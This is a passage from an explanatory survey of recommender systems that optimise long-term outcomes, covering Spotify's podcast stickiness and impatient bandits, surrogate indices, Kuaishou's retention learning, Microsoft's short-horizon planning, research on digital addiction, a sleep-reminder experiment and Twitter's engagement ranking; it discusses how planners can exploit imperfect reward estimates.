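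Umemoto and colleagues tested the model on data about language learning, cooking, beer and films, and on artificial data. It helped predict what people would choose and how they would rate it. But the researchers could check its skill estimates against true skill levels only in the artificial data. People may also choose for reasons other than gaining skill, such as cooking something elaborate for guests. The model also can't represent people losing skill.

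### How a planner could exploit the estimate

Using such a model as a reward would let the recommender influence the choices that serve as evidence of skill. If it recommends a soufflé and the user makes one, her estimated level may rise even if the soufflé collapses. A planner could get all its reward by recommending elaborate recipes, and later failures would not reduce that reward because estimated skill never falls.

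Exercises with marked answers are harder to exploit, but still vulnerable. In the knowledge-tracing example, the model assumed that a student without the skill guesses correctly 20% of the time, but on a true-or-false question she would be right half the time. Her estimated skill would rise by about 0.07 on average even if she had learned nothing, so a tutor rewarded for skill gain would favour true-or-false questions. Rewarding rises while ignoring falls would make this worse. If she answered right, wrong, then right, the two rises would add up to 0.76, although the estimate would end only 0.35 above where it began.

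Chung and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in their simulator. It learned to choose the hardest level every time, even though it was rewarded for matching difficulty to skill. This is probably because very hard problems always teach the most in the simulator, so a student quickly reaches the level at which they are the right choice. If the student described above starts the module at $E$ = 6, always choosing the hardest level would earn 0.25, then 0.5, then 1 for every later problem, for a total of 13.75 out of a possible 15 over 15 problems. A real beginner might have given up by the third problem, but the simulated students could not quit. The researchers added a penalty for hard problems in the first three steps.

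A one-step tutor can exploit these errors too, but a planner can also steer students into situations where the estimate is most wrong. One defence is to reward results on a real test. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* describes a system that assigned activities in an online course. Its reward was based on the difference between a learner's test scores before and after the course, according to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*. The system compared favourably with two other ways of assigning activities when learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout were considered together. A tutor can still teach to the test, and the score, like a subscription renewal, arrives too late to show which activities helped.

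## Podcasts at Spotify: recommending shows people keep listening to

The results of a podcast recommendation can also take a long time to appear. Someone who tries a show today may drop it after one episode or still be listening two months later, and will see many other recommendations in the meantime. Spotify built a recommender that takes those two months of listening into account. Maystre and colleagues first described it in February 2023, and Spotify now uses the approach to recommend podcasts to hundreds of millions of listeners.

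### Trying a show and keeping it

Spotify used to rank new podcasts by the chance that a user would listen to them at least briefly. But the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. A famous guest can get many people to press play once. People may return to a show out of loyalty to the host or because it is a useful short news bulletin, and a first click is weak evidence of either. Maystre and colleagues compare this difference to the one between the clickability and engageability of news articles at Outbrain, although Outbrain's lookahead rule counted only one further click.

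The old system described each user's tastes and each show by a list of numbers, and used these to predict who would try what. The researchers added a second list for every show. To calculate it, they took people who had discovered the show anywhere on Spotify at least 60 days earlier, and counted the days each person came back to it in the 59 days after discovering it. They then fitted the numbers that best predicted this count from a person's tastes. They call the prediction "stickiness", and it depends on the user as well as the show, so a true-crime series can be sticky for one person and not for another.

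### The value of one recommendation

The reward is 1 for each day on which a user listens to a given show. The value of recommending show $a$ is then

$$\big[P(\text{listens today}\mid a\text{ shown})-P(\text{listens today}\mid a\text{ not shown})\big]\times\big[1+\gamma V_a(z^+)-\gamma V_a(z^-)\big]$$

Here $V_a$ is the expected number of later days on which she listens to the show. It depends on her listening record with that show, which is $z^+$ if she listens today and $z^-$ if she doesn't. The formula multiplies the recommendation's effect on listening today by the effect of listening today on the total number of listening days. The full Q-function has one more term, for everything else she listens to, but that term is the same whichever show the system recommends.

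Take two invented shows that a user has never heard, with γ = 1 and a limit of 60 days:

| | Celebrity interviews | Daily news |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she listens today if recommended | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| Chance if not recommended | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Later listening days if she listens today | 2 | 9 |
| Later listening days if she doesn't | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Value of the recommendation | 0.29 | 0.59 |

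The old system would recommend the interviews, but the news is worth twice as much.

For unfamiliar shows, Spotify simplified the formula to the chance of a listen multiplied by (1 + stickiness), which gives 0.30 and 0.60 here. The simplified formula ignores what would have happened without the recommendation. To check whether this mattered, the researchers looked at users from whom the system withheld its chosen recommendations. These users were about a tenth as likely to discover the chosen show as users who saw the recommendation. At Amazon, by contrast, most clicks on recommendations came from people who would have reached the product anyway.

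The full formula matters more for familiar shows. Suppose a user has a 90% chance of playing her favourite podcast today if Spotify recommends it and an 85% chance otherwise, and that playing it raises her expected later listening from 39 days to 40. Playing it adds two days of listening, counting today, so the recommendation is worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 days. For a show she dropped a month ago, a recommendation might raise her chance of playing it from 2% to 20%, and playing it might raise her expected later listening from one day to six. That recommendation is worth 0.18 × 6 = 1.08 days. Maystre and colleagues found a similar pattern in the records of three podcasts, where a recommendation often seemed to add most for people who had listened little. This evidence is correlational, and they had not yet tested recommendations of familiar shows on users.

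Choosing the show with the highest value is the improvement step of policy iteration, which the bookstore used too. Spotify ran this step once, for one part of the app, and estimated $V_a$ from what people did under the existing recommenders. A show's stickiness therefore includes the effect of any reminders Spotify normally sends.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula values each show separately, on the assumption that recommending one show doesn't change how much people listen to others. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is probably false. If the daily news replaces another news podcast on the same nine mornings, the formula still counts nine extra days. A good recommendation might also lead someone to related shows, and a bad one might make them close the app.

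The second assumption is that the listening record carries all of a recommendation's later influence. The proposed record is a set of moving averages, which the system updates every day by

$$z_{\text{new}}=\alpha z+(1-\alpha)\times(1\text{ if she listened, }0\text{ if not})$$

with several values of α. A person who listens for the first time today has averages of 0.5 for α = 0.5 and 0.1 for α = 0.9. After a week without listening, they fall to 0.004 and 0.048. The first average mainly shows whether she listened in the last few days, and the second also reflects earlier weeks.

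The record leaves out how she found the show. Someone who searched for it by name may be keener than someone who tapped on a banner, so a model trained on both may overestimate the banner's effect. The researchers could check this in a live test, where the predicted number of return days almost exactly matched the actual number after banner recommendations. The record also counts a day with a few minutes of listening the same as a day with three episodes.

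Their theory also assumes that every user has the same fixed chance of leaving Spotify, whatever the service recommends. The system can therefore credit a recommendation for starting a podcast habit, but not for keeping a subscriber who was about to cancel.

### Two live tests

The first test used a banner near the top of the app's home screen. Editors in twelve markets each picked between 3 and 74 shows, all exclusive to Spotify. Spotify randomly assigned millions of users to the old method, the new one, or one of two simpler versions that used a show's average stickiness for everybody. For one week, the banner recommended each user a single show they hadn't heard, and the researchers tracked their listening to that show for 60 days.

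With so few shows to choose from, all four methods picked the same one for about 37% of users. Among the other 63%, the new method raised listening time for the recommended show by 81% over 60 days, compared with the old method. People listened to it on 32% more days, although fewer people tried it. Median listening time also rose by more than 80%, so a few heavy listeners can't explain the result.

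These figures imply about 37% more listening per active day. Because the system maximised days, not minutes, some of the gain in minutes may come from longer episodes. The 81% figure also covers only the show that the banner recommended, so it is weak evidence of a change in a person's total listening.

The second test measured listening across the app. It ran for nine weeks on "Shows you might like", a row of up to 20 podcasts near the top of the home screen, with tens of thousands of eligible shows. Another system picked about a hundred candidates for each user, and the test changed only their order. Compared with ranking by the chance of a listen, the new method had these effects:

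| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Minutes spent on all podcasts in week eight | +1.7% |
| Minutes spent in the first six weeks on podcasts discovered in that time | +6.2% |
| Users with at least one lasting discovery in the first six weeks | +5.4% |

A lasting discovery is a show that someone listened to on at least three days and for at least two hours in total. All the measures include shows that people found elsewhere in the app.

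A gain of 1.7% is large for reordering a single row. It took weeks to build up, so a short test would have underestimated it. The gain also shows that the new habits didn't just replace listening to other podcasts, which was one way the first assumption could have failed. But the three measures leave out music, and people may have listened to less of it.

These tests are better evidence for a longer horizon than those at the bookstore or the banks, because both methods used the same model of who would try a show. The old ranking is the simplified formula with γ set to 0, so the tests included the comparison that the earlier ones lacked. They still measured success by listening, which doesn't distinguish a habit people value from one they would rather break.

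### Noise, credit and separate teams

Maystre and colleagues name three obstacles to planning over months: measurement, attribution and coordination. The measurement problem is that one recommendation has a tiny effect compared with the ordinary variation in how much people listen. To show how serious this is, they went back to the banner test and estimated the value of the old and new methods in three ways:

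1. Average each user's total podcast listening over 60 days.
2. Average only the listening to the recommended show.
3. Multiply the share of users who tried the show by the average listening after 7,000 discoveries, as Spotify's system does.

The first approach couldn't detect a difference between the two methods, even with 2.56 million recommendations. Its standard error was more than 350 times that of the third approach. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the first approach would need about 350², or more than 120,000, times as much data to match the third.

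That saving depends on the formula's assumptions. If they are wrong, the third approach gives a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The first approach is also a crude baseline because it doesn't adjust for how much each person listened before the test. Adjusting for that would probably narrow the gap.

Attribution means deciding which recommendation deserves credit for a habit. Suppose a banner introduces a listener to a show and a search result reminds her of it two weeks later. The formula credits the banner with the listening that usually follows a first try, given the reminders people normally get. It credits the search result only with the increase in expected listening at that point. Neither gets credit for listening that would have happened anyway.

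Coordination is difficult because separate teams run different parts of the app. With the formula, each team can keep its own model of immediate responses and multiply the model's predictions by stickiness estimates from a central team. This lets each team improve its own part while the others stay as they are, but it can miss improvements that require two teams to change at once. For example, people might enjoy a monthly show but forget about it. The banner team sees low stickiness and doesn't recommend the show, so hardly anyone tries it and the home-page team has no reason to add reminders.

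### How far the system looks ahead

Maystre and colleagues chose 60 days because that is long enough for podcast habits to show and short enough to measure in an experiment. They weighted all 60 days equally. A discount factor of 59/60 per day, or about 0.983, would give roughly the same horizon. The earlier systems for news and products, with γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, had horizons of about 1.7 and 10 recommendations.

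The two invented shows illustrate the difference. If the later listening days are spread evenly over the period, the simplified formula gives these values:

| Discounting | Celebrity interviews | Daily news |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.4 per day | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.9 per day | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| None, with a 60-day limit | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With γ = 0.4 the interviews still score higher, and with γ = 0.9 the shows are nearly tied. Even these calculations overstate how much weight the earlier systems gave the future, because those systems applied the discount after every recommendation rather than once a day.

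### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Stickiness takes 60 days to measure, so Spotify can't measure it for a show that came out last week. Its system gave such shows a default value. One way to avoid the wait is to predict the late outcome from early signs. Medical researchers do this when they judge a cancer treatment by tumour size instead of survival, and they call the early measure a surrogate.

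Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into a single prediction of the late outcome $Y$:

$$\mu(s,x)=E[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x]$$

where $S$ stands for the early outcomes and $X$ for what was known about the person beforehand. Researchers estimate this prediction from older data in which the late outcome is known. They then run a short experiment and compare the average prediction in the two groups. Suppose that in the older data each extra listening day in the first week goes with four more days over two months. If a new ranking adds 0.05 days to the first week, its estimated long-term effect is 0.2 days.

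This gives the right answer under three conditions. First, the treatment must be as good as random, given what was known beforehand. Second, it must affect the late outcome only through the early ones. Third, the early outcomes must predict the late one equally well in the older data and the experiment. Spotify's assumption about the listening record is a version of the second condition.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of follow-up. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years, with standard errors 35% lower than those from waiting for the nine-year data. As at Spotify, the estimate is more precise because the method ignores variation in the late outcome that the early ones don't predict.

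A recommender can also use the index as its reward. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) took a similar approach to promotional discounts at the Boston Globe. After the first month of data, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy that maximised revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing one. The index-based policy did about as well as one trained on the actual 18-month results, though Sigerson and colleagues point out that this comparison had little power to detect a difference.

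### When early signals mislead

The main danger is a hidden cause that drives both the early and late outcomes. People with a lot of free time click more this week and are also more likely to be around in a year, but getting people to click more doesn't give them more free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change can then raise short-term engagement while lowering retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. At Pandora, estimates of the long-term effect of ads from ordinary listening data were often wrong, sometimes even about its direction. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the surrogate index to cases with such hidden causes.

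The platform researchers at the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, where random assignment removes this problem. But a company needs at least as many long experiments as it has surrogates, and few companies have run enough. The researchers also found that elaborate indices often do no better than the early value of the outcome itself, such as the effect on listening days in the first week. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a Netflix study, is more favourable to the index and concludes that running more, shorter tests is probably worth some loss of reliability.

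A permanent change, such as a new ranking method, also keeps affecting people after the test ends, so the first week's behaviour can't show its whole effect.

A surrogate can also stop predicting long-term outcomes when a company tries to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the platform starts sending a notification every seven days, more people will be active on day seven, but this may no longer predict whether they are active on day 60. A recommender that maximises a surrogate is especially likely to cause this problem, because it searches for anything that raises the surrogate.

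### Learning about a new show before day 60

McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) proposed a different use of early signals in *Impatient Bandits*. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) added a proof and a live test in an expanded paper with the same main title. Their method is a bandit whose reward is the number of days a listener plays the show in the next 60. It treats early listening as an imperfect guide to that number:

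1. For each new show, start with a belief about how many listeners will come back on each of the next 60 days, based on the history of earlier shows.
2. Every day, update the belief with all the listening so far, including that of people who discovered the show yesterday.
3. For each user, draw a possible 60-day pattern for every show at random from these beliefs, and recommend the show with the highest total.

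The second step lets the system learn before any 60-day result arrives. The third step is Thompson sampling, which the maths tutor and the Melbourne guide also used.

For example, suppose earlier shows averaged 6 listening days per listener with a standard deviation of 2, and that first-week listening has a correlation of 0.8 with the 60-day total. If a new show's first week is 1.5 standard deviations above average, and enough people have tried it to make that figure reliable, the estimate rises to 6 + 0.8 × 1.5 × 2 = 8.4 days. The uncertainty falls from 2 to 1.2. (The numbers are invented.)

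Zhang and colleagues measure how much such early information is worth with a quantity they call the value of progressive feedback, or VoPF. Under their bell-curve assumptions, it satisfies

$$e^{-\text{VoPF}}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance with early signals}}{\text{variance without them}}}$$

They proved an upper limit on the reward the algorithm loses by not knowing which show is best. Early signals multiply this limit by $e^{-\text{VoPF}}$, apart from a small rounding term. In the example, the factor is 1.2/2 = 0.6, so the limit falls by 40%.

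They also ran simulations with real listening records from 200 podcasts. One algorithm scored shows only by whether listeners came back on the second day. It kept losing reward even after a long time, because second-day returns didn't reliably identify the best shows. An algorithm that waited for complete results did about as badly for the first 60 days and then improved. The impatient bandit did almost as well as an algorithm that had all 60 days of results immediately. But its advantage over waiting disappeared when the researchers replaced its beliefs based on earlier shows with uninformative ones.

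The live test compared the method with the system that Maystre and colleagues had built. It lasted two months and involved hundreds of millions of users. Both systems filled the same podcast row and differed only in their stickiness estimates. For recently released shows, discoveries per recommendation seen were nearly 30% higher, and listening days over the next 60 days were more than 50% higher. Across all shows, listening days rose by 7% and minutes by more than 10%, while discoveries fell slightly. Spotify later adopted the method for all users.

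The increase in discoveries of new shows is surprising, because the old system should have favoured discoveries. It gave all shows without 60 days of data the same stickiness, so it ranked them against each other only by the chance that someone would try them. Perhaps it estimated that chance poorly for new shows, and early signs of loyalty also helped to identify the ones people wanted to try.

The measures count only listening to shows that people discovered through the row, so they don't indicate whether total listening rose. The result is strong evidence for using early signals, but it doesn't establish whether deliberate exploration would also help, because the tested version ranked shows by its best estimates, without the random draws in the third step.

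Other recent Spotify systems have been optimized or tested over shorter periods. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a bandit that decides how to mix music, podcasts and other content on the home page. Spotify deployed it in March 2025 with short-term engagement as its reward, leaving long-term satisfaction for future work. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) describes a generative model that generates candidate podcasts for the existing ranking system. In a 21-day test, the model raised listening outside people's usual habits by 5.4%, and the part of that listening that went to new shows by 14.3%, without lowering overall engagement or satisfaction. The test was too short to show how many of those shows people still played after two months.

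## Short video: rewarding return visits

Spotify measured the listening habits that people form with particular podcasts. A short-video app can't easily do the same, because a person may see hundreds of clips in a day and rarely comes back because of any one of them. Kuaishou, a Chinese app with more than 400 million daily users, instead trained a recommender on how soon people return to the app itself. This training should penalize clips that people regret watching, if the regret keeps them away. But people also go back to things they wish they could use less, so return visits may not be a good measure of user value.

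### Learning from the time between visits

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, set the problem up as a Markov decision process in which each step is a request for six more videos. The state includes the user's age, gender and location, her reactions to videos from the last three requests, and the videos available. Eight existing models predict her response to each video, such as how long she will watch and whether she will like it, comment on it or follow its creator. The planner's action is to choose eight weights between 0 and 4, and the app shows the videos with the highest weighted sums:

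$$f(a,x_j)=\sum_{k=1}^{8}a_k\,x_{jk}$$

Here $x_{jk}$ is the $k$th prediction for video $j$, and $a_k$ is its weight.

In an invented example, a prank video scores 0.8 for watching and 0.1 for following, while a cooking video scores 0.5 and 0.4. If watching has a weight of 2 and following a weight of 1, the prank video ranks higher, by 1.7 to 1.4. If the weights are 1 and 3, the cooking video ranks higher, by 1.7 to 1.1. Choosing eight weights is much easier than choosing among millions of videos, but if two videos have the same eight predictions, the planner can't favour the one that is more likely to bring the user back.

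The return time is the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. The planner tries to minimise the discounted total

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-1}T_i$$

where $T_i$ is the return time after session $i$ and γ is 0.95. The discount applies only between sessions. If it applied to every request, the return time after a session of 50 requests would carry only about 8% of its weight at the start of that session, and the planner would mostly ignore it.

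This gives a horizon of roughly 20 sessions, which is almost three weeks for someone who opens the app once a day but two days for someone who opens it ten times a day.

### Correcting a noisy reward

People may return late because they are busy, whatever the app showed them. Cai and colleagues therefore divide each return time by a prediction of it. They take a cutoff $T_\beta$ that 60% of return times fall below, and train a model to predict the chance $p$ that a user will return before the cutoff. The cost of a session is then

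$$\min\left(\frac{T}{(1-p)\,T_\beta},\;3\right)$$

Suppose the cutoff is 20 hours. A regular user with an 80% chance of returning sooner has a predicted return time of 0.2 × 20 = 4 hours, and an occasional user with a 20% chance has one of 16 hours. If both return after 8 hours, the regular user's session costs 2 and the occasional user's costs 0.5. (Strictly, the prediction is a lower bound on the average return time.)

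The correction may remove some of what the planner needs to learn. If the prediction uses what happened during the session, a dull session will raise both the predicted and the actual return time, and the ratio may hardly change. Cai and colleagues don't say what information the prediction uses.

The limit of 3 also means that the regular user's penalty stops rising after 12 hours, so a day away is penalized the same as a month away. A user who never returns has no return time, and the paper doesn't explain how the system handles this case. The reward is therefore better suited to making active users return sooner than to stopping people from leaving for good.

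The other corrections deal with differences between users and with delayed rewards. Very active users return much sooner than others, so the system trains separate policies for more and less active users to keep the very active ones from dominating. The policy may change a lot in the hours or days before a reward arrives, and Cai and colleagues describe giving less weight to examples that no longer match it.

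Return times also give the planner little guidance during a session. The system therefore adds immediate rewards for watch time, likes, follows, comments and shares, and a bonus for exploring when a user's history looks unfamiliar. The policy gives these rewards and return times the same numerical weight, though they are in different units. So Kuaishou added retention as a goal but still rewards engagement.

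### Small gains from many users

Cai and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users based on Kuaishou data. A version that counted only the next return averaged 2.001 days between sessions. Counting later returns as well, with γ = 0.9 and nothing else changed, reduced the average by about 2%, to 1.961 days. Adding the corrections and extra rewards reduced it further, to 1.892 days.

The live test compared the new system with a standard method of searching for ranking weights. After about 100 days, users of the new system opened the app 0.45% more often, or about one extra time every three weeks for someone who normally opens it ten times a day. The number of people using the app each day was 0.2% higher. Retention was 0.053% higher after one day and 0.063% higher after seven.

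The gains rose slowly for 80 days and then sharply for 20, which the paper doesn't explain. A two-week test would probably have missed much of them. The live test also didn't include the same learner trained only on immediate rewards, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding return visits.

Kuaishou later tested a successor to this system, described in *AURO* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2023; presented at a conference in 2025). AURO is meant to handle constant changes in user behaviour. The average chance that a user would return the next day ranged from 70% in one week to 81% in another. AURO learns a summary of the current situation that reflects how well its policy is doing. When it explores, it tries several possible weightings and discards those with low predicted value. In a two-week test with about 25 million daily active users, it raised seven-day retention by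 only 0.014% over the earlier system. Comments rose by 0.8%, and people marked fewer videos as disliked.

Such small effects still matter to a company of this size. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* reports a 0.021% rise in weekly retention when Kuaishou's short-video feed accounted for the long-term value of relationships between viewers and creators. The paper describes a gain of 0.02% as millions of additional active users, but 0.02% of 400 million users is 80,000.

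Work on retention has continued in 2026. *SaFRO* (2026) presents a ranking method for Kuaishou's video search and compares it with the 2023 system and AURO. *SWIM* (2026) tests a method that chooses among about 70 complete lists of videos for Kuaishou's main feed. Over a week, the method raised time in the app by 0.351% and seven-day retention by 0.048%, with a 95% range for retention of 0.01% to 0.09%.

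Meta has tried using psychology to decide which videos deserve credit for a user's return. According to the peak–end rule, people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. *Can Psychological Heuristics Enable Long-Term Optimization* describes a retention model for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed, that uses this rule to identify the memorable moments of a session. In a long field experiment, the model increased daily users and sessions, a gain worth about $555 million a year in revenue by the paper's estimate. That is good evidence of value to Meta, but it doesn't show whether the extra visits were good for users.

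### A bonus at the end of each session

Kuaishou's planner has to learn how its choices affect a long series of visits. Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, propose a simpler method, which they developed at Microsoft. Short Horizon Policy Improvement, or SHPI, plans one session at a time and adds a bonus for what is likely to happen afterwards. It starts from the identity

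$$\frac{\text{reward}}{\text{month}}=\frac{\text{reward}}{\text{recommendation}}\times\frac{\text{recommendations}}{\text{session}}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{month}}$$

A bandit optimizes only the reward per recommendation. Planners like those at Outbrain and Alibaba also optimize for longer visits, but they don't account for how today's visit affects the number of later ones.

Mazoure and colleagues illustrate the difference with an online shop. A recommender that plans within sessions learns to show products that meet the customer's immediate need, and makes a sale every time. But customers never discover what else the shop sells, so they don't return to buy it. SHPI sometimes gives up a likely sale to show them something new.

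For a session with $k$ recommendations remaining, it maximises

$$\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\gamma^m r_{t+m}+\gamma^k V^\mu(x_{t+k})$$

The sum is the reward within the session, and the last term is the bonus. $V^\mu(x)$ is the expected later reward from a user who ends the session in state $x$, if the existing system $\mu$ makes all later recommendations. SHPI can estimate $V^\mu$ from old logs before it starts planning.

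Suppose a session of familiar products earns 1.0 and leaves the customer with an expected later value of 2.0, while a session that introduces new products earns 0.6 and leaves her with an expected later value of 3.0. The familiar products score higher on immediate reward, but if the later value is added as a bonus, ignoring discounting, the new products score higher by 3.6 to 3.0. If the bonus were calculated for the best possible future policy, even a bandit that added it after each recommendation would make the best choices.

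As with early signals of podcast listening, the estimated bonus can mislead if keener customers both look at more new products and return more often.

One test used 120,000 interactions from 10,000 users of a real subscription service. In a simulator fitted to these data, with a reward based on users' likelihood of renewing, SHPI averaged −0.29, compared with −0.69 for the existing policy, −1.02 for an ordinary planner and −1.53 for a contextual bandit. SHPI was the only new method that beat the existing policy, but its lead is uncertain because the margins of error were 0.21 for SHPI and 0.30 for the existing policy.

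Another test, in a simulator of online product recommendations, varied the reward as well as the method. When Mazoure and colleagues trained SHPI on clicks, it scored 0.02 on the long-term measure, compared with 0.11 for the bandit. When they trained both on the long-term reward, SHPI scored 0.33 and the bandit −0.02. Another method that looked only one step ahead scored 0.25 with that reward. The margins of error are wide here too, but planning ahead seems to have helped only with the long-term reward, and that reward may have provided much of the benefit without planning. The researchers left live use for future work.

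### The case for return visits

A misleading title may win a click and even a few minutes of viewing, but the viewer learns that the app wastes their time and can stop using it. A return-time reward also gives a recommender no reason to prolong a visit for its own sake. If a reader left a news site as soon as she learned whether her train line was closed, and returned the next morning, her first visit would count as a success.

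The best evidence for this argument comes from Meta. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Adding the answers to a model based on people's behaviour raised its accuracy in predicting next-day returns from 78% to 83%. The researchers then trained another model to predict the answers for videos nobody had rated, and moved videos up or down the feed based on its predictions.

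In a 14-day test of the ranking, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36%, and people pressed "not interested" 2.6% less often. In the 2026 version, Bakhshi and colleagues describe the retention outcomes as "short-horizon".

But when the same researchers asked other users whether a video had been worth their time, the answers didn't improve the prediction of next-day returns at all. This is weak evidence, because one video is a small part of a day's viewing, but it fits the possibility that people return for reasons other than having spent their time well.

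Suppose one feed holds people for 25 minutes with clickbait, and they stay away for 30 hours afterwards. A feed of useful videos holds them for 18 minutes, and they return after 12 hours. A third feed holds them for 22 minutes and leaves them checking the app again after four hours, although they had meant to stop. Watch time favours the clickbait, and return time favours the compulsive feed. (The numbers are invented.)

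### Habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured how much more people use social media than they would choose in advance. They distinguish habit formation, in which use today increases demand tomorrow, from self-control problems, in which people use more than they had planned. A habit such as keeping up with a favourite podcast can be good, but habit formation combined with poor self-control makes overuse grow.

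In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned two treatments independently, so some people got both:

- A bonus paid people $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less.
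- A limit feature let people set daily time limits that would apply from the next day. They could ignore the feature, but 78% set limits that actually restricted them and kept using them. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

The lasting effect of the bonus is evidence of habit. If people judged the apps afresh on each visit, use should have recovered when the payments stopped. People's use of the limits is evidence of self-control problems, because someone who always used her phone as she intended would have no reason to restrict herself. People were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limit feature for three weeks.

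Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less a day. This is more than twice the direct effect of the limits, because using the apps less today also weakens the habit. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to costs. The participants were volunteers, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect.

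In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that the effect of self-control problems varied widely, adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The bonus improved overall well-being by a modest 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, with no significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. In a newer trial that the brief cites, giving up Facebook or Instagram for five more weeks improved a similar measure by about 0.05 standard deviations.

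These results don't mean that a third of visits to Kuaishou are unwanted. The experiment measured minutes on other apps, before short video became so popular on them, and it didn't test what recommenders contributed. People can also overuse a service and still get a lot from it. The brief puts the annual cost of overuse in the United States at about $20 billion, while estimates of the benefit to users of a single platform run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

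But the experiment undermines the assumption that people return only because they value what they got last time. A planner rewarded for return visits gets more reward from any habit it creates, and the most from users who find it hardest to stay away. A longer planning horizon makes this worse, because more of the habit's later visits count towards the reward.

Courts have begun to rule on whether platforms are responsible for such habits. According to Allcott and colleagues, the March 2026 decision in K.G.M. v. Meta found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive social media platforms. By June, thousands of other lawsuits had made similar allegations, and state and federal legislation had targeted design features that critics consider addictive. A finding of liability doesn't establish how much of people's use is unwanted, or how much of it a recommender causes.

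### Sleep reminders that increased late-night use

In spring 2022, a large Chinese short-video app tried to reduce its own late-night use. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a week, the app ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each user had received one. The researchers analysed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 from the comparison group.

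Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the treated group, and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, so the effect on those who did must have been larger. Luo and colleagues estimate it at 93%, but that percentage is relative to average late-night use across all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night during the experiment. The people who received reminders probably already used the app at night more than average, so their percentage increase would have been smaller.

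The researchers think the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. When these people responded to the reminders, the recommender detected their interest and showed them more entertainment. For the next eight weeks, games took up a larger share of their feeds, and books and news a smaller one. This lasting change supports the researchers' explanation better than the idea that people enjoyed a new kind of video for a few days.

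Luo and colleagues interpret the result as a better match between videos and tastes. But they measured use, not sleep or well-being, and a video watched at 3 a.m. can suit someone's tastes and still be bad for her. A recommender that rewards quick returns would count the extra late-night visits as an improvement.

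## Twitter's timeline and simulated feeds: when engagement and user value part

The Chinese video app could measure how much people watched after midnight, but not whether they were glad they had. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users of Twitter, now called X, about individual posts. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, they recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and collected two timelines for each. One held the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The other timeline held the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed.

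The researchers needed the chronological timeline because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will get an angry feed under any ranking, and the comparison shows what the algorithm adds to that. Participants rated the tweets from both timelines mixed together in random order. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means more in the algorithm's timeline:

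| What participants reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more hostility towards political opponents (+0.24) and made readers feel worse about the other side (−0.17). They made readers slightly happier too (+0.12), so the algorithm seems to have favoured strong feelings in general, and anger much more than other emotions.

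In Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the site with an algorithmic timeline than with a chronological one. But they only slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and they liked the political posts it chose less than the most recent posts from accounts they followed.

The audit covered a single moment for each participant, and real users scroll past most tweets without judging each one. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm had also influenced the chronological timeline, since people tend to follow accounts it has shown them.

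### Ranking by what people say they want

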